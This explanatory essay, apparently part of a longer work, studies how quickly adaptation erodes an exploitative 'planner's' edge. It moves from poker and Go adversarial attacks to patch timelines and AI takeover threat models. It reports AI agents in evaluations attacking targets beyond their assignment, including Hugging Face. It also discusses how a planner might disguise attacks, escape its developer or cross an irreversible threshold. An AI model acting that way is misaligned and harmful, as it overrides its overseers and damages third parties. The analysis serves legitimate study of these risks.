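In January 2017, a program called Libratus played four professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet all their chips. After 20 days and 120,000 hands, Libratus was $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is about $14.70 a hand. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by the program's developers, Brown and Sandholm, puts the probability of such a result arising by luck at about 2 in 10,000, if the hands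 were independent. Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

The professionals pooled their observations to find flaws in the program's play, even though they were competing with each other for prize money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the organisers divided another $120,000 according to how much better each player had done than the worst of the four, so a player who told the others about a flaw was helping his competitors.

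Libratus had flaws that opponents could find. The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to calculate, so Libratus worked out its basic strategy for a simplified game that allowed only certain bet sizes. In the first two rounds of betting, it usually rounded any other bet to the nearest of those sizes.

In a simplified example, the pot holds $100 and a player with a worthless hand bets $150. The bluffer wins $100 if the program folds and loses $150 if it calls, so the bluff breaks even when the program folds 60 per cent of the time. For a $200 bet, the break-even rate is two thirds. A program that treats the $150 bet as $200 will therefore fold two thirds of the time instead of 60 per cent, and the bluffer will make an average of about $17 per bluff.

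At the end of each day, Libratus analysed the first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most, chose some that were far from any size it had prepared for, and calculated responses to them overnight. If a calculation had converged by morning, Libratus added the response to its strategy. In the example, the $17 would be gone the next day. The professionals in effect showed the program which weaknesses to repair, and each repair also worked against opponents it had never met.

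An earlier repair took longer. Claudico, a previous program from the same laboratory, lost to four professionals in the spring of 2015. According to Communications of the ACM, Sandholm and his students scrapped it and started again. They returned with Libratus about 20 months later. The overnight repairs were fast because Brown and Sandholm had foreseen that kind of gap and built a procedure for filling it. We can't tell from the match how much the overnight repairs added to the winning margin, since no version of Libratus played the professionals without them.

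### Why near-equilibrium play leaves little to exploit

Libratus did little to exploit the professionals' mistakes. Brown and Sandholm explain that a program that tries to exploit an opponent usually becomes exploitable itself. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors game, the planner made 25 cents a round by always playing paper against someone who overused rock. If that opponent had switched to scissors, the planner would have lost a dollar a round. A planner that mixed the three moves evenly would have made nothing from the opponent's habit, but no opponent could have beaten it on average.

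The even mixture is the equilibrium strategy of rock-paper-scissors, and Libratus was designed to play something close to the equilibrium strategy of poker. In poker such a strategy can also make money, because an opponent who calls a large bet with a hopeless hand loses chips even to a player who isn't looking for that mistake.

Brown and Sandholm measure the danger by a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more it would lose, on average, than a perfect strategy would against the opponent best able to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round, always playing paper has an exploitability of a dollar a round, while choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability has none. They could calculate exploitability exactly only for small versions of poker. In one, a program that rounded unfamiliar bets to the nearest prepared size had an exploitability of 1.465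 big blinds a hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. The figure fell to 0.119 for a program that worked out a fresh response to the actual bet, as Libratus did in the later rounds.

They also found that an earlier refinement, which removed actions the program would rarely take, tended to improve results against programs that did not adjust. But it made the strategy more predictable and so easier for an adapting opponent to exploit.

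A planner would ideally exploit weak opponents without exposing itself to strong ones. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that reads the history of previous hands to do this. It won significantly more from opponents with built-in flaws and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies. The tests used Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, which have only a few cards, so it is unclear whether the method would work in a game as large as the one Libratus played.

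### Go programs that lose to bad players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found ways to beat KataGo nearly every time. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it is far stronger than any human professional when it searches ahead. It learned mainly by playing against itself. An idealised version of that process leads to an equilibrium strategy, which nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training did not reach one.

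The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points under the rules for computer play. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then repaired this weakness completely with one simple rule, which forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

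The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it learned a different strategy. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unmodified KataGo when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions a move. Deeper search weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

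For most of each lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring, so KataGo had no earlier signal to change its play.

Amateurs can beat the attacking program at Go, but its trick is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the research team studied the program's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

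Many professionals and enthusiasts had used and played against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in about three years. A search designed to find them then succeeded with about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### Repairs that did not hold

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's official training began to include positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, though these made up only 0.08 per cent of its practice games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched just 32 positions a move.

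Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired networks. Its win rate recovered to 47 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. This training took 1,155 GPU-days, or less than twelve days on 100 of the graphics chips they used. The developers had taken about five months to bring the repair to that point, though they were also improving the rest of KataGo's play.

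In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest for another year. The table shows how the strongest cyclic attacks did against each successive version after the attacker had trained further. The figure for the December 2023 version at the deeper search comes from *Beyond the Board*, which describes the same research.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
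|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers were improving too, so the rise from 47 to 65 per cent doesn't mean that the repairs were making KataGo weaker. But nearly a year and a half after the first repair, a newly trained attacker could win more than half its games against a program that no human could hope to match on even terms. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and the attacker uses them to revive a group that had looked dead. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

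They then tried to get ahead of the attackers by training KataGo to beat the latest attacker, training the attacker to beat the new KataGo, and repeating this for nine rounds. With enough search, each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it had trained against, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. Yet the last attacker won 42 per cent of games against the last KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. Another attacker, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, used less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

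In these experiments, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences against them. Repairing a known weakness therefore took much less computing power than finding the next one before an opponent did. The defender also had to find every weakness, because an attacker needed only one.

The repairs may have failed because KataGo learned too little from each one. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human who has learned to avoid one version can easily avoid the others, but KataGo seems to have learned them more or less separately. A planner can lose many advantages at once if its victims learn a general lesson from being exploited, but if they learn only to avoid the last trick, the planner can keep using small variations on it.

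### Does a different design help?

KataGo's type of neural network mainly processes local patterns, so it might have trouble with a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a strong Go program that used a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against it. After further training, the attacker won 78 per cent, even though the transformer searched 65,536 positions a move.

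Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs. In games that began with a ring already forming, the original attacker succeeded 24 per cent of the time against the combined network and 70 per cent against a conventional one. The combined network was better at recognising the pattern, but they did not train a new attacker against it. The pure transformer had looked even safer until someone trained a new attacker against it. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of such programs.

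Programs that play games other than Go also have exploitable weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several methods of training agents to play the fighting game *Street Fighter*. A program trained to exploit the finished agents beat each of them more than half the time. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently with simple strategies, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

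### The value of a private copy

Libratus and KataGo were both stronger than the people they played, but people managed to exploit only KataGo's weaknesses. Part of the reason is that Libratus's training method kept it near equilibrium. Access probably mattered too. The professionals could study Libratus only by playing it, at about 1,500 hands each a day, and a flaw they found one day might be repaired by the next. The researchers who attacked KataGo had their own copy, which never changed, and they could practise against it in private as much as they liked until the attack worked.

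We don't know how well Libratus would have withstood the same kind of attack. Nobody could calculate its exploitability in the full game, and an attacker with a copy might have found a weakness that four people missed in 20 days. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might defend itself better if it updated while attackers were still trying to learn an exploit.

A planner could be either the attacker or the target. If its rivals use AI systems that anyone can buy or download, it can practise on a copy and reveal its method only when it is ready. It may not need an exact copy, because people have used the cyclic attack to beat several programs besides KataGo. But the planner may also have a weakness like KataGo's that a much weaker opponent could exploit. It would be harder to attack in this way if it kept its software private and updated it often.

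People can also catch up with a stronger program by learning to play better. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He had spent months studying the program. He doesn't seem to have needed a trick. In the deciding game, he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points. A professional commenting on the match said that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if people had not spent the past ten years learning from AI.

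Some analysts had thought that Shin might need a handicap of six stones. Shin was more cautious than his supporters, and said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two. The match shows that human skill can keep improving for a decade after a machine overtakes it, but this is slow compared with an attacker that gets round a repair in twelve days.

### Attackers who arrive before the patch

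When somebody finds a flaw in software, the company that makes it writes a patch, and every user then has to install it.

Attackers now exploit software flaws much sooner. The security firm Mandiant estimates the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to zero in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the latest estimate as minus seven days. The average is negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists.

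Another security firm, Rapid7, measured how long published flaws took to appear on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a year, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because attackers take months to use some flaws. The first attack may come some time before the government lists the flaw.

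These averages cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and most flaws are not known to have been exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as the year before but only 0.8 per cent of the number disclosed. A company that could quickly predict which flaws attackers would choose could fix those first and leave most of the others for later.

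### Patches that wait to be installed

Defenders have become slower to patch flaws. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully dealt with 26 per cent of the flaws on the government's list, down from 38 per cent a year earlier.

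Organisations may have been doing just as much work despite the decline, because the median organisation had 50 per cent more of these flaws to patch than in the previous year. If it patched 38 out of 100 flaws in the first year and 39 out of 150 in the second, the share would fall from 38 to 26 per cent although the number of repairs hardly changed. This rough calculation fits the argument in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* that people are reporting many more flaws while the capacity to fix them stagnates. Some programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws have closed because they could not keep up.

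If attackers begin to exploit a flaw five days after its publication and a company patches it after 43 days, the company is exposed for 38 days. That figure is only an illustration, because the two medians come from different datasets. Exploiting flaws has become the most common way for intruders to get in, accounting for 31 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's study, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*.

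It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) emphasises the report's claim that attackers using AI can now do in hours what used to take months. But according to CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause*, Verizon's researchers think the rise in breaches is due more to the growing inability to keep up with patches than to AI. They expect newer AI models to make the problem worse.

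### If AI speeds up both sides

AI can also help find flaws, write patches and test them. If it halved both delays in the last example, attackers would need 2.5 days and defenders 21.5, so the company would be exposed for 19 days instead of 38. Equal proportional improvements would therefore help the defender, because the defender's delay is longer.

AI may speed up repairs less than attacks, partly because an attacker has fewer people to consult. Suppose the company spends three of its 43 days deciding what to do, ten testing the patch, and 30 waiting for a time when it can shut down its machines. If AI speeds up the deciding and testing tenfold, the total falls only to about 31 days. A bank may be unwilling to shut down its payment system at noon on a weekday, however quickly a program can write the patch.

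Faster discovery can even hurt defenders for a while. A company that can install 40 patches a month keeps up if 40 arrive. If AI helps researchers find more flaws and 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. If AI then lets the company install 80 a month while 60 still arrive, clearing the backlog takes another year. Until a flaw is patched, any attacker who finds it can use it.

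The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates from data from the research organisation METR that the length of task the best AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time doubles about every 4.2 months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, it grows by about a quarter during the 43 days that a typical patch takes. A defence that was adequate when the company began its repair may therefore face a better attacker by the time the company finishes.

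The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the Institute also tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated targets, without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. These figures measure how often a system can and will carry out such an attack in a simulation, but not how soon a real company's staff would notice, whether they could cut the attacker off partway, or how many companies would have repaired the weakness beforehand.

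### Nine days in July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an evaluation of cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The timeline is fairly well documented, and the dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from reports in Fortune and Axios.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
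|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups published their investigations | 46 |

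Hugging Face must have detected the attack by 16 July, so detection took five days at most. Identifying the source took nine days, which is quick compared with the 43 days organisations typically take to install a patch. But the attack lasted only three days, and OpenAI contained the agents a week after it ended.

The delay in finding the source mattered because only OpenAI could switch off the agents, and it first had to realise that they were its own. Hugging Face could protect its own systems as soon as it knew about the attack. By contrast, KataGo's developers knew who was attacking their Go program, because the researchers published their methods and sent them the games.

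A planner that wanted to keep an advantage would try to lengthen each of these steps, for example by making its attack look like an ordinary fault or somebody else's work. A six-week investigation could still prevent the next attack, but it could not undo the first.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give defenders more time by limiting access to a new system. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest on its scale. Two days later, it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the restrictions gradually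 through a programme called Daybreak.

In principle, the testers can use the model to find flaws and have them repaired before attackers have a comparable model. Suppose the testers find a flaw on the first day, and the software's maker needs 20 days to write a patch. If attackers get a comparable model after 10 days, they may find the same flaw and use it for 10 days before the patch is ready. If they get it after 30 days, the patch will already be available.

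Customers still have to install the patch. If the typical customer takes 43 days, the repair will be complete on day 63, more than a month after the attackers get their model. Attackers might not need to wait for the model, because anyone can study a patch to learn what was wrong with the old version. The head start therefore helps most against attacks that come before the patch, which have pushed Mandiant's average below zero. It helps much less with protecting customers who are slow to install patches, unless the developer also uses the time to help them.

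The developer only partly controls how long a head start lasts, because a rival may release an equally capable model or somebody may steal the original. Restrictions also keep the model from many honest defenders. A small hospital that runs old software needs repairs as much as a large bank does, but the bank is more likely to be among the first testers.

Restricting who can buy access to a system does not limit what the system does inside the company that built it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of OpenAI's own tests. If a planner can act on its own, any head start for defenders has to begin before the developer first runs it with access to the outside world.

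## When the response comes too late

A head start is worth most when the damage would be permanent. Police may still recover the money a year after a bank robbery, but if a spy sells the design of a weapon, the buyers will still know it after the spy is arrested. Adapting to a planner therefore protects people only if they adapt before the planner has gained something they cannot take back.

### A race to a threshold

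This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A planner's edge yields g units a day at first, and this daily gain halves every h days. As in the earlier example of a planner and its rival firm, the edge yields about 1.44 × g × h units over its life. By day t, the planner has collected a fraction 1 − 2^(−t/h) of that total. Suppose nobody can reverse the planner's gains once they reach a threshold of 10 units.

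With g = 1 and h = 10, the total is 14.4, and the planner crosses the threshold on about day 17. By then, the edge has lost more than two thirds of its strength, but the loss comes too late to prevent the crossing. If people adapt twice as fast, so that h = 5, the total is 7.2, and this edge is never enough to reach the threshold.

The planner may have more than one edge, though. If it finds a new one every five days, its income settles at an average of 2.9 a day when each edge has a half-life of ten days, and 1.4 a day when the half-life is five. Even with the five-day half-life, it crosses the threshold on the eleventh day, sooner than it would have with a single edge with a ten-day half-life.

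The planner can also exploit a single edge harder. The table shows what happens if it doubles its starting gain and people respond by adapting faster.

| Starting gain per day | Half-life in days | Total gain | Crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14.4 | Day 17 |
| 2 | 5 | 14.4 | Day 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.5 | Day 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.7 | Never |

In the third row, pushing harder reduces the planner's total gain by a fifth, so its exploitation is self-undermining, but the planner also crosses the threshold about five days sooner. A planner that wanted the most income would hold back, while one that only wanted to cross the threshold before anybody could stop it would push harder, unless it expected a response as strong as the one in the last row.

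People may also respond all at once. If everyone stops dealing with the planner in the first row on day 14, it has collected 9.0 units and falls short of the threshold. If they wait another week, it has 11.1 and passes it. They could make up for a slow response by raising the threshold. A firm that can survive losing up to 15 units could withstand this advantage until it ran out, much as a large population can survive while resistance spreads.

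The threshold is often hard to locate in practice. A planner that has made $10 million by fraud has not crossed it if a court can freeze the account, but it may have if it has spent the money on copying itself to computers that nobody can trace. The same sum can be recoverable or decisive, depending on what the planner does with it and who can still intervene.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage, the highest threshold in the debate about AI, is a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that whether a project gains this advantage depends on the size of its lead and the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project seven weeks ahead would finish a two-week takeoff before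 its rivals started, but in a five-year takeoff, rivals seven weeks behind would have nearly the same abilities throughout.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that someone could gain a decisive advantage even if takeoff is slow. By his summary, many people who expect a slow takeoff conclude otherwise because they think progress will be spread across many projects, rivals will trade for technology or steal it, and coalitions will form against whoever is ahead. Kokotajlo thought at the time that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year technological lead could probably have conquered the rest. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and he thought leads of that size were fairly common.

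Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 300 useful ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 a year, the company is three years ahead. If AI then lets everyone work ten times as fast, the rivals will discover those ideas in less than four months. The lead the company needs to dominate its rivals shrinks from 30 years to three, but its actual lead shrinks by the same factor, so it is no closer to dominating them.

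The company could keep its three-year lead only if it also added to its private stock of ideas ten times as fast. Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays the same. If most useful ideas are public, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks. The argument for a decisive advantage therefore depends on how much progress happens inside one organisation. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30 per cent of the relevant research would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but does not derive the figure.

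Rivals may also find it harder to catch up than this model implies. Many ideas leak when employees change jobs or spies recruit someone, and AI may not speed up either much. If secrets take a year to leak, a company stays one year's worth of progress ahead at today's pace of research, but ten years' worth ahead if research becomes ten times faster. Kokotajlo thinks this will make a decisive advantage more likely than it was in the past, though he is unsure whether it outweighs the shrinking of leads.

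He also thinks a company might gain control of a government without a war, through lobbying and political campaigns, perhaps after its own AI systems had gained control of the company. A coalition watching for an attack might not recognise this as a reason to act.

### Copying the winner

Other people may be able to copy a planner's good strategy. Mathematicians use this idea to prove that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark never puts a player at a disadvantage.

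In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and AI. The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. If such an AI controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and people controlled the other 99, people should then end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano offered this as a premise for other arguments and did not claim to have proved it.

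Replying to Christiano, Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they do not understand it. Trading firms failed to match Medallion's returns partly for this reason and partly because its methods were secret. Christiano answered that people would not need to understand the strategy if they had capable AI systems of their own. Such a system could work out which resources were worth having and acquire them for its owners.

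For this to work, the owners' AI must be about as capable as the planner while remaining under their control. Wei Dai doubts they can have both. If the AI defers to its owners when they are wrong, their mistakes will put it at a disadvantage. If it overrules them, they have to trust that it understands what they really want. Christiano thinks a good system would follow the preferences its owners would have after careful thought, but he and Dai did not settle how the system would learn those preferences.

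Christiano accepts that strategy-stealing can fail in other ways. Some people care little about the distant future, so they may not compete for influence over it. Others may hand their resources to a badly designed AI because they think at the time that doing so is a good idea.

Some strategies also work only for whoever uses them first. If a planner disables its rivals' computers, they cannot disable the planner's in return, even if they understand what it did. A planner might also demand concessions by threatening an attack that could destroy both sides. People could make the same threat, but the planner might not believe them, since people have more to lose than it does.

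Even when copying works, it only stops the planner from pulling further ahead. In the threshold model, a rival that copied the edge on day 12 could take half of the remaining gains. The planner would already have 8.1 units by then, and its half of the rest would bring it to 11.3. To keep the planner below 10, the rival would have had to start copying by about day seven.

### Sabotage by rival states

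Governments might sabotage a dangerous AI project instead of waiting to copy it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would do this to any state that tried to dominate them through AI. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on the computers training the system and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

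Sabotage could stop a project in a way ordinary adaptation cannot, because saboteurs do not have to match the planner's abilities. A state with no advanced AI could still cut a power line. Large data centres are also hard to hide and use a lot of electricity, so rivals would know where to attack.

The saboteurs would still have to act in time. Suppose a project needs 200 days to get from the first clear sign of danger to a decisive advantage. A rival that takes 60 days to confirm the sign, 60 to decide and 30 to carry out an attack would have 50 days to spare. If AI halved the time the project needed but the rival's government still took 150 days, the attack would come 50 days too late.

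Governments may never get a clear sign that an AI project has become dangerous. Early-warning systems can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its latest model is slightly better than the last one or far better. Governments might attack a harmless project by mistake, or hesitate over a dangerous one.

A state could also become much more powerful without making an obvious bid for dominance. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the paper, notes that if AI can do most jobs, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much computing it can devote to running AI. A country that added data centres every year could pull steadily ahead without giving its rivals a strong reason in any single year to risk a war.

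Deterrence of this kind applies mainly to states. A planner that escaped from its developer might have no data centre of its own to lose, and if it had copies in a dozen countries, bombing one building would not stop it. Its rivals could deter it only if they could find most of the copies.

### Small forces that conquered empires

Some historical responses to a small attacker came too late. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that a small AI might take over a much larger world. The Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean from 1507 onwards, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

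Kokotajlo argues that better weapons alone cannot explain these conquests. The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and guns, but there were few of them and the people they attacked could kill them. Some of Albuquerque's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had more experience of conquest. Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, and Pizarro, who had presumably learned from this, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at a meeting. The Incas, however, seem to have had no warning from Mexico.

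Both empires did adapt. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlán in 1520 with heavy losses. In 1536, a few years after Atahualpa's death, Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But the Spaniards already held the Inca capital and had local supporters, and Manco could not retake the city. The Incas might have saved their empire if they had been able to defeat Spanish forces this way in 1532.

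The most common objection is that disease was responsible for much of the conquest. Smallpox swept through Tenochtitlán before the final assault, and Macmillan's history textbook *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says that Cortés owed the city's fall to it as much as to his military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that he still had to fight his way into the city against a huge army. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa still had about 40,000 soldiers nearby when Pizarro's 168 men seized him, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The epidemic may have helped Pizarro more by dividing the empire than by reducing the number of its soldiers.

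Disease does not explain Albuquerque's success, but his goal was easier. He wanted to control ports and trade routes, not whole empires, and he had more support from home. In 1513, he also failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

Cortés's local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison with a small AI. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlán. The war was largely between Mexican peoples, many of whom resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

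Kokotajlo takes the Spaniards' alliances as evidence of their diplomatic skill, and thinks an AI might win in the same way, by advising one group of people against another until it was in charge. If so, a planner might need few resources of its own, as long as the population was divided and some people thought they could use the planner against their enemies. The usual claim that people will respond to a planner assumes that they will mostly respond against it, but the Tlaxcalans became Cortés's most important allies.

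Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI. He also picked conquerors who succeeded, though he points out that all three came from the same small part of the world within a few decades, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the same advantages in weapons and experience did not bring success everywhere. Europeans conquered little of inland Africa until the late nineteenth century, partly because tropical diseases killed so many of them.

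### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, had passed details of the design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Weeks before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency had estimated that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

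The Soviet Union had a stolen bomb design, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the four years between the first American test and its own. Similarly, a rival that stole the weights of an advanced AI model could copy the file in hours, but might need years to build enough data centres to run it on the same scale.

It is unclear whether the Americans ever had a decisive advantage. According to declassified figures, they had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. Nine bombs would have destroyed several cities, but the Soviet Union had recently won a war in which it lost more than 20 million people, and its army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A much larger arsenal might have been decisive, but by the time the Americans had one, the Soviet Union had bombs too.

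Some prominent people proposed using the monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, by war if necessary. American leaders decided against it for several reasons, including the likely losses and moral objections. Bostrom points out that an AI might have fewer such doubts. The Soviet Union caught up in time partly because the United States had held back for four years, so the case gives only limited reassurance.

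### How long AI developers stay ahead

Leads in AI have been much shorter. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has calculated how long each model stayed at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

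A model typically holds the lead for seven weeks, but a company often holds it for longer because its own newer model takes over. The table counts consecutive leading models from the same company as a single lead, using Epoch's release dates and scores.

| Company | Leading models | Lead began | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 | 194 |
| OpenAI | o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | June 2025 | 161 |
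| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 | More than 180, still leading in June 2026 |

By this count, OpenAI was ahead for all but 23 days of the year to June 2026. The margins were often tiny. In June, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an uncertainty of several points in each score. Epoch ranks models by the best estimates of their scores and counts any increase as a change of leader. If it had counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would have been somewhat longer.

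So one company can stay slightly ahead of its rivals for a long time. This fits Kokotajlo's picture of cars that stay a few seconds apart, and gives no sign that any company is pulling away. But a small lead could still matter if the takeoff were fast, and in the threshold model a lead of 17 days was enough to matter.

Models that anyone can download are further behind, and many of the people a planner might exploit would depend on these models for defence. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, but the gap varies by model. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7 on Epoch's index. The first closed model to score higher, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out seven months earlier.

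All these figures describe released models, but developers have more advanced ones that the public cannot use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners had been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. A model could therefore have large effects before its developer released it to the public.

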